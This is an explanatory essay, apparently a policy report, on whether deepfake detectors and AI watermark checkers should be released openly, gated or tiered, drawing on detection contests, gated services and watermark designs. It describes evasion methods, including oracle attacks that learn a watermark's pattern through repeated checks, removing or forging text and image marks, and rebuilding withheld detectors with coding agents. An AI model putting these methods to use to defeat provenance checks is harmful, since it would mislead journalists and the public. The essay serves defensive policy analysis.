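The team therefore disclosed both the flaw and its cause, and anyone who knew the cause could guess the remedy. Lyu conceded at the time, in *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, that forgers could add blinking. By 18 September, a Deseret News story described the test as already falling behind. The following June, Lyu wrote in TIME's *'Deepfakes' Are Videos Designed to Trick You Into Thinking They're Real* (2019) that "the latest generation of deepfakes has adapted". The change was probably gradual, because Lyu's written testimony to Congress that September, *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2019), still listed unrealistic blinking among the signs of a fake.

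Lyu believes that publication helps forgers, and told Congress that they "can adjust the generation algorithm whenever a new detection method is made public". But in his accounts of the blinking case, he does not identify any developer who changed a tool because of the test. He establishes only that blinking fakes came after the announcement.

Blinking fakes would probably have come anyway. Anyone who watched the videos closely could see the fault, and Gizmodo noted that earlier papers had already pointed to it. Better training material would also have removed it by accident. In his testimony, Lyu describes forgers training their models on a few minute-long videos of the target. At 25 frames a second, one minute gives 1,500 frames. If the target blinks 15 times, for a fifth of a second each time, the eyes are shut in about 75 of them. A forger who switched from photographs to video to get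 a better likeness would have given the model examples of closed eyes without having heard of the detector.

The announcement may well have hastened the repair, but some developers could already have been working on it, given that three months is a short time. The change histories of the open-source face-swapping projects might settle the question, since they record who changed what and when. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about the effect of publishing a trained detector, because a forger could use this disclosure without any software, whereas most detectors rely on traces that nobody can describe in a sentence.

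### Eyes and heartbeats

Lyu's later work on eyes gives better evidence of why generators improved. A person's two eyes face the same scene, so their reflections should nearly match, but in faces made by generative adversarial networks they often did not. In Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*, an interview from about 2022, Lyu again says that publishing a method lets the makers of generators take advantage of it, but he attributes the improvement in eye reflections to newer models and much more training data. He also says a deliberate fix would have been harder than it sounds. A forger could copy the reflection from one eye to the other, but the two should differ slightly, and software can check for that difference.

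By January 2026, the eyes had largely stopped being useful for detecting deepfakes. In a University at Buffalo article (2026), Lyu writes that the latest video models, which developers built to keep a face consistent from frame to frame, no longer produce distortions around the eyes and jaw. Viewers dislike flickering faces, so commercial developers had a reason to fix this flaw that had nothing to do with evading detectors.

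A missing heartbeat may stop being a reliable sign of a deepfake even if no one tries to fake a pulse. Skin transmits light slightly differently as blood pulses through it, so software can estimate a pulse from video of a face. Lyu's 2019 testimony lists a missing heartbeat as a sign of a fake, so forgers had years to learn of it. A later study, which BBC Science Focus describes, found that deepfakes can have realistic heartbeats. Forgers usually start from a "driving video", real footage of a person whose features or identity the software then changes, and the fake can keep that person's pulse. The researchers saw this in fakes they had made themselves.

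Researchers publicised a sign, and some years later fakes no longer showed it. From the dates alone, this would look like successful evasion. The blinking case followed the same sequence.

### A detector kept back

Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, has tried withholding a detector. After a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022, his group built software that learns from verified footage how 780 features of Zelenskyy's face, gestures and voice vary together, including a lopsided smile and certain arm movements. A video that departs from the pattern in several ways is probably not him. According to Communications of the ACM, the software was right every time when it used all 780 features. The group described the method in a journal but kept the code private, hoping to slow the generators' progress.

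This is close to the exposure level that Leibowicz and colleagues call a published but untrained model. Footage of the president is plentiful, so a well-staffed propaganda unit could build a rough copy of the detector to practise on. The perfect score also comes from the group's own tests, so it doesn't measure how the detector would do against someone deliberately imitating those mannerisms.

Generators may become able to evade a detector even if no one attacks it. In his 2026 article, Lyu describes systems that model how a person moves, sounds and speaks as well as how they look, so that the result "behaves like person X over time". Developers want this because it makes a digital double more convincing. It would also reduce the mismatches that Farid's software measures, even if the software's code stayed secret.

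### Facebook's contest

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook sponsored with Microsoft and the Partnership on AI, is a cleaner test of why detectors fail. Teams competing for a share of $1 million trained their detectors on videos that Facebook had filmed and altered for the contest. Facebook then ranked the detectors on data from real users. Leibowicz and colleagues give the results of two entries.

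| Entry | Accuracy on Facebook's own videos | Accuracy on user data | Rank on Facebook's own videos | Rank on user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | about 83% | about 57% | 1 | 905 |
| Competitor 2 | about 82% | about 65% | 4 | 1 |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the first entry's lead over guessing shrank from 33 points to 7, a loss of almost four-fifths. The second entry lost about half of its lead. Nobody had made the user data to evade detection. Release could not have caused the drop either, because the winners were chosen on these scores and made their designs public afterwards.

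If Facebook had skipped the second test and published the first entry as an 83% accurate detector, its real accuracy would have been 57% from the first day. But if Facebook had only measured this on its own platform a year later, the apparent drop would have looked like proof that forgers had studied the detector.

The experiments by Neekhara and colleagues show what a forger could have done with the winning designs once they were public. But a forger hardly needed them. If the best entry's errors fell evenly on real and fake videos, it missed about 35% of undisguised fakes, so someone who made three different videos could expect one to pass.

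In October 2020, Mind Matters (2020) relayed a report that Facebook planned to keep its own detector's code closed. This plan isn't evidence of how the closed detector performed. Facebook could have learned a good deal by running the closed detector and a released one on the same uploads for several years and comparing how quickly each got worse.

### Detectors that age

That comparison matters because detectors also lose accuracy over time. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), at the Alan Turing Institute, built a deepfake detector with an AUROC above 99.8% on then-current fakes. On fakes made with techniques from six months later, its recall (the share of fakes it catches) fell by more than 30%. The detector was new, so the developers of those techniques are unlikely to have practised on it. They may have practised on older detectors with similar weaknesses, in which case past releases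 could have contributed to the fall.

A decline of that size in half a year would hide all but the largest effects of release. To separate the two, an investigator needs a similar detector that nobody published, and must test both on the same new fakes:

effect of release = fall in the published detector's detection rate − fall in the private detector's.

Suppose a published detector and a private one both catch 95% of fakes at the start, and a year later the published one catches 55% and the private one 65%. The published detector's detection rate fell by 40 points, but it would probably have fallen by 30 without release, so the release accounts for the other 10.

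Even this estimate can be wrong in either direction. Evasion transfers between similar detectors, so forgers who practise on the published one may also learn to evade the private one, and the subtraction then understates the harm from release. If the private detector's owner retrains it during the year, the subtraction overstates the harm. The histories of blinking, eye reflections and heartbeats include no such comparison, so they can't be used to quantify the effect of release.

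### The US government's identity tests

Commercial identity checks show that secret products can do badly in independent tests. The US Department of Homeland Security tests the software that companies use to verify customers online through its Remote Identity Validation Rally. One part covers liveness checks, which judge whether a live person is in front of the camera. An impostor might try to defeat them with a photograph or a mask.

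Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for 18 products. Twelve were passive, meaning they judge the picture without asking the user to do anything. Eight of the twelve met the standard for letting genuine users through, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That product accepted 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Of the six active products, which require the user to do something such as move, three were good enough at stopping attacks. Document checks did worse, with one product out of seven meeting the target for security, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

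Liveness checks and document checks differ from detectors of AI-made media, so these error rates cannot be used to estimate how often those detectors fail, but the same caution about secrecy applies. Vendors generally keep the workings of liveness and document checks secret, and most of these products still let too many attacks through. A bank therefore cannot assume that a product is good because it is closed.

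The programme now covers deepfakes. A September 2026 department announcement, listed by Newsroom America, invites applications for deepfake data sharing and for tests of documents, selfies and attack detection. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the second rally includes benchmarks for deepfake detection and that the department plans to name the products in the third.

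Naming the vendors is itself a disclosure. The earlier results were anonymous, but vendors with good scores identified themselves, so the public knows some of the strong products and none of the weak ones. Results that named every vendor would let a bank replace a weak product. A fraudster could also learn from them which products are worth attacking, but would still have to find out which one a particular bank uses.

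### What forgers and propagandists do

This evidence doesn't show whether real attackers test their work against detectors. Camille François of Graphika, a company that investigates influence campaigns, testified at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2019 that propagandists become more sophisticated after investigators detect them and their techniques. But she was talking about networks of accounts and the traces they leave, not software that scores a video. Propagandists can see when a platform removes their accounts, so they get feedback without access to a detector.

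François nonetheless favoured exposing campaigns in public, because exposure makes them harder to run. She also warned that outsiders know little about them, and said no data were available on important parts of even the best-documented campaign, Russia's against the United States. If propagandists do run their videos through detectors in private, investigators could easily have missed it.

In the Forcepoint interview, Lyu says that people who run fake accounts on LinkedIn, Twitter and Facebook used to steal photographs of real people but moved to AI-generated faces, partly because these are harder to trace. A generated face has no original photograph for an investigator to find, though an AI detector might flag it. The switch suggests that these people worried more about someone finding the original of a stolen photograph than about AI detectors, at least at the time.

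Other signs are ambiguous. In University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes deceiving fans of celebrities on TikTok* (2022), Lyu says that deepfake videos tend to be "low quality to hide particular artifacts". But the aim may be to hide them from human viewers rather than from a detector. Cheap tools and repeated compression also produce poor videos, even when no one is trying to hide anything.

Many fakes do harm without passing any test. As an expert witness in a case about pornography made with a victim's face, Lyu learned that videos with obvious faults still drew many viewers. The Zelenskyy fake was also unconvincing, yet it reached social media and a national news website. Dinusha Frings, head of the European Association for Biometrics, told a workshop in October 2024 that deepfakes need not be advanced or even believable to spread disinformation, Optics & Photonics News reports. An attacker can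 also avoid AI detectors by not using AI. The widely shared video that made Nancy Pelosi sound drunk was real footage that had been slowed down.

Speed can also make evasion unnecessary. Leibowicz and colleagues invent a bully who doesn't mind if a platform removes his video, as long as it stays up for a few hours, and a market manipulator who needs to fool trading software for only a fraction of a second. These examples aren't evidence of what real people do, but they show why an attacker has little reason to study a detector that works too late.

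Attackers have most to gain from practising on a detector when it can block a fake before it reaches anyone, as it can in a bank's identity check or a platform's upload screening. A site that hosts abusive pornography probably runs no detector, and a private message may not pass through one. The harm from releasing a detector should therefore depend on where organisations use it, or similar ones, to block fakes.

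Live deepfakes may shift most of the work of evading detectors from fraudsters to the developers of the tools they use. Lyu expects deepfakes to move from finished clips towards faces and voices generated during a video call. A fraudster can rehearse the call, but can't submit the fake to a detector in advance and keep the version that passes, because it doesn't exist until the call begins. Nor can the fraudster correct a fault once the victim is watching.

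## The case for open, gated and tiered access

### The consultations

The record of real detector releases doesn't show how much evasion they cause, so people who build and use detectors have had to debate access without knowing this. Much of the debate comes from a few consultations held by WITNESS and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, media and civil society groups.

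*Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* describes workshops that the Partnership on AI held in May 2020 with about 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology and forensics. For their paper on the detection dilemma, Leibowicz and colleagues then consulted ten people: three from research and development at global media organisations, three from large technology companies, two machine learning researchers and two human rights experts. The group met three times for an hour and had three weeks to comment on early ideas. WITNESS (2021) reports that early in 2021 it and the Partnership ran focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, fact-checkers, activists and community leaders from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. A workshop with about 50 organisations followed, and Stray and colleagues set out the considerations behind it.

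WITNESS's later work draws more on practical experience. According to its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, WITNESS based its TRIED benchmark on cases submitted to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the views of the force's specialists, and consultations with journalists, fact-checkers and technologists.

Such evidence can show what users need and which risks worry them, but not how often forgers exploit a released detector. The consultations also aren't independent of one another. Leibowicz and Ovadya helped write both the dilemma paper and the account of the larger workshop, and the focus groups consisted of people who had attended earlier WITNESS meetings. The organisers opened those groups by explaining the dilemma and offering controlled access as the default. Many participants leaned towards it, but the groups also asked for open tools, and that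 request is stronger evidence because the framing favoured controlled access. The TRIED cases probably exaggerate how often tools fail, because people usually send experts the items they can't resolve themselves.

### Publishing for everyone

Although Siwei Lyu believes that publishing a detection method helps forgers, he built the DeepFake-o-Meter, a free website that runs several detectors on an uploaded file and publishes their source code. In the University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), he complains that anyone checking a file often "has to go through someone like me", which takes too long when a fake is spreading. He also objects that other tools do not disclose their algorithms and give only one answer, which could be biased.

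Lyu argues that openness also improves detectors, because they need training examples of what circulates online. The site received over 6,300 submissions in about ten months, and users can let researchers use their uploads for training.

A free service can provide much of this without publishing any weights. Lyu gets new examples from visitors to his site that he would not get from people running a downloaded copy. Outsiders can also measure the errors of a closed product, as the Department of Homeland Security did with identity checks. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS offer a benchmark for evaluation, not training, which a company could use to test a detector it keeps private.

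The better argument for publishing weights is that users can then run and change the detector themselves. anlen and Wojciak point out that some users have unreliable internet connections or hold footage too sensitive to upload. They also cite tests in which open detectors did badly on real-world deepfakes but improved significantly after further training on similar material. In one case from Sudan, the Rapid Response Force's experts struggled to verify a recorded conversation because their tool could not process the local language. Local researchers could try to retrain such a tool if they had its weights, enough recordings and enough computing power.

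Open access can also cause harm unrelated to evasion. In March 2021 a video appeared in which a detained politician in Myanmar, his face and voice distorted, said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi. People ran it through an online detector, which labeled it fake with more than 90% confidence, but the video probably wasn't a deepfake. WITNESS concludes that open tools without support or context are "more dangerous than useful". A private detector with the same flaw would have misled fewer people, though it could still have misled a newsroom that trusted it.

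### Keeping the detector back

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, describe a Zelenskyy deepfake detector that they do not expect to release publicly "so as to slow counterattacks". They fear that an adversary could use it "to evaluate the realism of fake videos". They offer it to reputable news and government agencies, and to forensic researchers on request, so this well-known case of withholding is a case of gated access.

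Large platforms share the concern, according to the Partnership on AI's account of its 2020 workshops, which found that the risk of attack leads them to "avoid widely collaborating with others on detection methods". One expert at the workshops estimated that someone with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to create a generator that fools it. Nicks and colleagues later took less than a day to train a language model whose output an open text detector was much worse at detecting.

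Platforms may also withhold detectors for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice for society may conflict with an organisation's self-interest.

A secret detector is less useful to anyone who has to persuade others. WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* argues that "the more blackbox an approach is, the less convincing it will be" to the public. Secrecy is also a problem in court, because US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence can consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. A judge could let the other side's experts examine a secret detector in confidence, but a newspaper has no comparable way to convince its readers.

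Secrecy also protects a detector less the more it is used. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that "every time a detector is used, it becomes less likely to be effective" later, because a forger can learn from each verdict. Explaining the verdict makes this worse by showing the forger what to fix, but leaving out the explanation may make people trust the verdict less. As a compromise, anlen and Wojciak suggest publishing a detector's aims and the types of media it can assess, but not its source code or the specific manipulation patterns it looks for.

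### Publishing the method but not the weights

Many academics couldn't keep their detectors completely secret, because their careers depend on publishing. In 2021 Leibowicz and colleagues suggested that researchers could describe a detector without releasing the trained model. They wrote that this "may significantly increase the effort required to circumvent the model", reasoning that only people capable of original research would have the engineering skill, data and computing power to rebuild it.

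Engineering skill is now much less of an obstacle to rebuilding a detector from a paper. The AI evaluator METR measures how long a software task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before AI models fail half the time. The limit was about an hour in March 2025 and has risen rapidly since, and coding agents can now do tasks that would take a person a day. Rebuilding a detector suits a coding agent because the agent can compare its copy's accuracy with the published figure and try again if it falls short. METR did not test this task, but someone who could only apply other people's tools in 2021 can now probably get a working copy of an ordinary detector.

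Data and computing power still matter, though less when the training data are public. Tommasel and Rodriguez built a smaller but accurate copy of the text detector mdok using only its published description and a contest's public data. A company that trains its detector on users' private uploads is better protected, since a forger can't download them.

Withholding a detector's weights therefore does less to stop people from building a copy, but the copy is still imperfect. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a generator that got nearly every text past their copy but did less well against the contest's detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues' image attacks worked better with a detector's own weights than with six substitutes. The 2021 claim still holds in part, but the protection now comes mainly from the differences between a copy and the original.

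Those differences may be small for the Zelenskyy detector. Boháček and Farid say it needs at least eight hours of authentic video, which someone can collect in a matter of hours. Two detectors built from the same published measurements and similar footage would probably agree on most videos, so a forger may not need the one the researchers withheld.

Coding agents also weaken a compromise that a Partnership on AI committee proposed for Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. The committee wanted the winners to publish their papers promptly but hold back code and models for perhaps six months to a year, while trusted organisations got a licence to use them immediately. If an agent can rebuild a detector from the paper, the delay gives defenders much less of a head start. The delay could also leave small newsrooms that had to wait with an outdated tool, because detectors can become much less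 effective within six months.

### Different tools for different users

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", meaning neither too much sharing nor too little. They argue that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances. They propose tiered access, in which a few trusted organisations would share the strongest trained models. Civil society hubs would get weaker versions through a monitored service with a cap on queries, and would vet users in their own networks. A hub that vetted carelessly could lose access. If an item could do enough harm, the hub would send it to an organisation with a better detector.

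Stray and colleagues divide access into six levels, from most to least permissive:

1. Complete access to the source code, training data and software. Users can build better versions, but an adversary who gets in can easily work out the detector's blind spots.
2. Software that users run on their own computers. An adversary can take it apart and test as many variations of a fake as they like.
3. An open service to which anyone can upload media. The owner can monitor users and cut them off, but without limits on use, a forger can keep testing.
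4. A secured service for vetted users. The owner can suspend an account that makes a suspicious number or pattern of queries.
5. Detection on demand. Someone without the tool sends an item to an allied group that has it.
6. Access for the developer only.

These levels differ from the dilemma paper's five exposure levels mainly by including detection on demand. Detection on demand lets a small newsroom benefit from a strong detector without receiving a copy of it. A forger who poses as a journalist gets few verdicts and has to wait for each one.

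With tiered access, somebody still has to decide who is trustworthy. Technology companies mostly build detectors while civil society uses them, and Stray and colleagues say this creates an imbalance of power between the sectors and between richer and poorer countries. WITNESS reports that the focus groups said access "must be controlled AND open". Participants warned against assuming that a country's dominant media houses are trusted, or overlooking their ties to government and business. If the hub is a government-controlled broadcaster, an opposition journalist with a recording of police violence may not want to send it there.

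Hubs also need lasting funds. Both papers suggested First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, and it closed in 2022.

Accounts will leak as well. The Partnership on AI considers unauthorised access "a near certainty for any tool that is globally deployed", and suggests capping queries at a rate a person might reasonably need. A cap limits what a thief can do with a stolen account, but does not help if the thief copies the model. The top tier is therefore the weak point of the proposal, because several organisations would hold the strongest detector and one leak would expose it permanently. Having one organisation host the detector while the others send queries would reduce that risk.

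Access to the lower tiers could also help forgers evade the top-tier detector. If the hubs' tool is a weaker version of that detector, the two probably have similar blind spots, and a forger who practises on the hubs' tool may learn to beat both. The transfer experiments by Eddoubi and colleagues suggest giving the hubs a detector of a different design, even if it costs more to build.

### Gated services now running

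Northwestern University opened its Global Online Deepfake Detection System (GODDS) to journalists in July 2024. Journalists must register with an official newsroom email address, and administrators then approve or reject the account (Northwestern Security & AI Lab, *Global Online Deepfake Detection System*). A journalist uploads a file, several detectors score it, and an analyst reviews the scores and the context. The journalist should receive an answer by email within 24 hours, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024).

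The analyst is there because detectors disagree. *GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores 20 audio detectors gave a fake telephone message in which President Biden seemed to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. Several of the more precise detectors rated it fake, but some suggested it could be real. A newsroom that had used only one of those could have reported that the message was genuine.

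Postiglione and colleagues say they admit only accredited journalists to GODDS "for legal reasons", and Northwestern Engineering attributes the limit on numbers to a shortage of trained analysts. The team does not present these limits as a way to keep the detectors secret, and many of the detectors are public anyway. Human review would still slow a forger testing fakes on the system. At one answer a day, trying 1,000 variations would take almost three years, and an analyst would surely notice long before then.

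Gated access also excludes people who need help. A freelancer or human rights researcher without a newsroom address would have trouble qualifying. When Postiglione and colleagues described GODDS, it had served more than 50 journalists from a dozen countries, none of them in Africa.

Resemble AI, a company that sells detection, relies less on people to vet users. It automatically approves applicants for its free press tier if they have an email address at a recognised news outlet, and its staff review the others within one business day. Up to three people at an outlet share 90 scans a month. At that rate, the query attack by Hussain and colleagues, which needed about 2,150 queries for one frame of video, would take about two years per frame. But 90 scans are enough to test five versions each of 18 images, and five is the number Li and colleagues allowed per image in their test of public advice.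 Outlets can also pay for more scans or have the detector installed on their own machines, so the cap mainly limits free use rather than what they can learn about the detector.

WITNESS's force is the clearest example of detection on demand. Since 2023 it has passed suspicious items from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts, according to WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*. In one case from Mexico, journalists had run a genuine photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that labelled the photograph manipulated. The force's experts firmly concluded that the deepfake was manipulated, anlen and Wojciak report, though in other cases some experts declined to give a verdict because the file quality was too poor. For Brazil's October 2026 election, WITNESS set up its first regional force with Brazilian fact-checkers and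 forensic experts, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. Local partners may reduce the distrust of intermediaries that the focus groups described.

Access can also be limited to people whose faces need protection. Diarra (2026) reports in *Brazil* that the country's Superior Electoral Court and Google began a campaign in August 2026 to register candidates for YouTube's likeness detection. Registration helps candidates find fakes of themselves, but it doesn't help a reporter who wants to check a clip of a candidate.

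The non-profit TrueMedia changed its access policy twice in nine months. GeekWire reported that when TrueMedia released its detector in April 2024, it restricted access partly to keep adversaries from learning how to evade it, although its founder, Oren Etzioni, wanted to be as "permissive as possible". Help Net Security's *TrueMedia.org introduces deepfake detection tool* lists the eligible users as government officials, fact-checkers, campaign staff, universities, non-profits and reporters at accredited news organisations. Checking applicants' identities doesn't establish what they intend, and campaign staff sometimes have reason to make a fake. Approved users could also share links to the verdicts, so someone who made a fake might learn its result without an account.

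TrueMedia opened its deepfake detector to everyone in September 2024. The following January, after analysing more than 60,000 items, it announced that it would close the service (*We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology*, 2025). The project continues at Georgetown University as an open-source platform, with test access on request. Open-source code lets somebody else keep a detector running when its owner stops paying for it, whereas users of a closed service would lose access.

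TrueMedia's changes were also a rare chance to measure the effects of access by comparing its detector, before and after each change, with a similar one that stayed private.

### Proving where media came from

Some experts think the choice between open and closed detectors matters less than it seems. Generators improve because users want realistic results, so a detector loses its value whether or not its owner publishes it. On this view, effort should go into establishing a file's provenance (its origin and history). V.S. Subrahmanian, who leads GODDS, expects the visible "tells" of a fake to disappear, and says in Northwestern Engineering's announcement that background information, context and history will matter more. The Partnership on AI reports that experts at the 2020 workshops agreed that a verified copy of the unaltered original is a clear and useful way to show that someone has changed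 a file.

Leibowicz and colleagues urge defenders to get the makers of generators to build in signatures or watermarks, which app stores could require. A program can check for a deliberate signature far more easily than it can search for accidental traces, and most forgers depend on consumer tools. They expect this to stop a school bully but not a state laboratory. They present it as an addition to detectors, and Subrahmanian's system still uses detectors, so neither claims that access to detectors hardly matters.

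If detectors age quickly, releasing them does less harm but also benefits newsrooms less, so a short useful life doesn't settle whether to release them. Publishing a detector immediately would give honest users the most value from it, but a delay would protect it from evasion during the only months when it worked well.

anlen and Wojciak reject the idea that provenance could replace detection. They consider universal adoption of provenance standards impossible because of problems with implementation, trust and unequal access to technology, and call detection tools "indispensable". Social media and messaging apps often re-encode files, which can alter the data attached to them, and a recording from an old phone may have no provenance record at all.

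However, it is hard to prove with a detector that a video is genuine. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Rapid Response Force's experts concluded that the video was authentic but found it hard to produce evidence, because showing that nobody has manipulated a video is harder than finding signs that somebody has. If the person filming had used a camera that makes signed records, the experts would have had something to show the public.

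## Watermark detectors and laws that require public detection tools

A company that makes a generator can put a hidden watermark in its output to show where a file came from, so that nobody has to search for accidental traces. The watermark need not become harder to detect as the generator improves. But people can still remove it or copy it onto other content, and a public detector may help them do either.

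### What a watermark checker looks for

Text watermarks steer a model's choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes one common design. A secret key and the preceding word determine which words in the vocabulary are favoured, and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but a checker with the same key can count the favoured words.

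Suppose the key favours half of all words at each step. An unmarked passage of 200 words will contain about 100 favoured words by chance, and will reach 117 only about 1% of the time. A marked passage with 130 is therefore easy to recognise. If someone rewords half of it, the untouched half will have about 65 favoured words and the new half about 50. The total of 115 is just below a threshold of 117. In practice the loss is greater, because changing one word also changes which words the key favours next.

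The threshold comes from a calculation about chance, so the false positive rate doesn't depend on how closely the model imitates people. According to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), one assumption of this design's calculation is that the key's choices in different contexts are independent.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The model draws several candidates for the next word, and the key determines which one is used. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise them afterwards.

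Both designs need the model to have a real choice of words, which it often lacks when writing code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a 1% false positive rate, the checker caught 39% of 200-token prose passages (tokens are words or parts of words) and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, its AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

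Kerckhoffs's principle fits these watermarks better than it fits ordinary detectors, because the owner can publish the method and keep the key secret. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased text checker from the company's technical report. Such a copy is useful for testing the method, but it cannot read OpenAI's own marks without OpenAI's key. Some image watermarks have no separate key because a trained neural network reads the mark, so publishing that network leaves nothing secret.

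### What repeated checks reveal

Keeping the key secret may not be enough if anyone can use the checker. This problem first became pressing in copy protection, because a player that refuses pirated films or music has to contain a checker, so every buyer owns one. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a technology policy blog, explains that an attacker can take the device apart to find where it looks for the mark. An attacker who can't do that can still use the device as an "oracle", testing files to learn whether each has a detectable mark. The blogger and colleagues had used an oracle this way to analyse a music industry scheme.

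In the late 1990s Ingemar Cox, Jean-Paul Linnartz, Ton Kalker and others worked out how an attacker can use a watermark checker as an oracle to learn the mark's pattern. The attacker starts with an image whose mark is only just strong enough for the checker to find. A small change to one part of the image can then change the verdict, and the result shows how that part contributes to the mark. Enough of these tests reveal the whole pattern, even if the checker gives only yes-or-no answers. The number of tests grows in proportion to the size of the image, whereas guessing the whole pattern at once would take a number of guesses that doubles with each added element. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) presents a version, for one family of watermarks, that needs at most n + 1 checks for a signal with n values.

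A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image has a million brightness values. An attacker would need a little over a day at ten checks a second, but about 27 years with a cap of 100 checks a day. A cap therefore protects against this attack far better than hiding the score does. These figures are rough because an attacker may have many accounts or find a way to describe the image with fewer values, and a modern neural checker doesn't follow the simple rule that the old attacks relied on. If the owner puts the same pattern into every file, the attacker needs to succeed only once.

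Public detection tools create similar problems for text watermarks. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) finds that services that let anyone check a passage expose watermarks to simple attacks that remove or forge them.

### Removal and forgery

Removing a watermark makes an AI-made item look unmarked, while forging one puts a company's mark on something its model did not make. Someone who has learned the pattern of a simple image watermark can do both, by subtracting it from marked pictures and adding it to others.

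Forging a watermark may do more damage than removing one. Many generators add no mark, so a missing mark should never have counted as proof that a file is genuine. Removal therefore takes away a chance to identify a fake, whereas forgery produces a false result that looks authoritative. A government could add an AI company's mark to a genuine recording of police violence and then invite reporters to check it.

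A mark can mislead even without an attack. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude's mark can appear on ideas and text that came from somewhere else, because people use Claude to proofread and translate. A genuine photograph edited with an AI tool could presumably pick up a mark in the same way.

Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to misuse. If the watermark survives small edits, someone can take a watermarked paragraph, change "safe" to "unsafe", and leave the company's watermark on a statement that its model didn't generate. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* counts robustness among the features that attackers can exploit.

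Nemecek and colleagues describe designs meant for public checking, in which anyone with a public key can verify a mark but cannot forge one. However, the public key also helps people trying to remove the mark, because they can privately check altered files as often as they like.

How much a public checker helps a forger depends on the medium. Text watermarks are weak against rewriting even when the forger has no checker, so having one mainly helps the forger know when to stop rewriting. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the checker found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but in only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Nemecek and colleagues say translation also defeats this type of watermark, and they cite a theoretical result that someone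 able to judge quality and produce rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality.

Image watermarks are sturdier than text watermarks, so a forger who wants to remove one without spoiling the picture probably gains more from seeing a detector's verdicts. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that image watermarks can survive changes such as screenshots. However, some attacks on them work without access to a detector.

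### Who can read which marks

By late 2026 the largest companies had mostly opened their image checkers and restricted their text checkers.

| Company and medium | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|
| Google, images and video | Anyone, through Gemini |
| Google, text | No public checker |
| OpenAI, images and audio | Anyone, through a website or automated access |
| OpenAI, text | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
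| Anthropic, text | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| Anthropic, files with signed metadata | Anyone |

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and first tested a checking portal with journalists and media professionals. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* then announced that anyone could upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. In 2026 Google began extending the checks to Search and Chrome. By then, SecurityBrief reports, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. According to ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search*, Google chose to build checking into these products instead of launching a public portal. Gemini's answer combines the watermark check with the model's own reasoning about the picture. This gives an honest user more context, but it may make it harder to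 tell what the answer rests on, and it could give an attacker noisier feedback.

Google published the method and code for SynthID's text watermark but gives the public no tool for detecting the watermark in Gemini's output. Anyone can therefore study how attacks affect the method by using their own key, but they can't check whether a particular text still carries Gemini's watermark.

OpenAI held back a text watermark for years. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had debated the project internally for about two years and had had it ready to release for about one. OpenAI worried that people could remove the mark, that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at scale, and that detection would most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing. In 2023 it had withdrawn an ordinary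 text classifier because of low accuracy. It moved faster with images. It released a detection classifier as a research preview in 2024, and in May 2026 it opened a public tool that checks for SynthID marks and signed metadata. In July it added audio and let developers automate their checks.

OpenAI's images now carry Google's type of watermark, so the two companies' watermarks may share weaknesses. If the two versions are similar enough, an attacker could test attacks on whichever public checker has looser usage limits.

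In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. It limited the checker to approved applicants, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". This concern is about honest users drawing the wrong conclusion, which could happen even if nobody tried to evade the checker.

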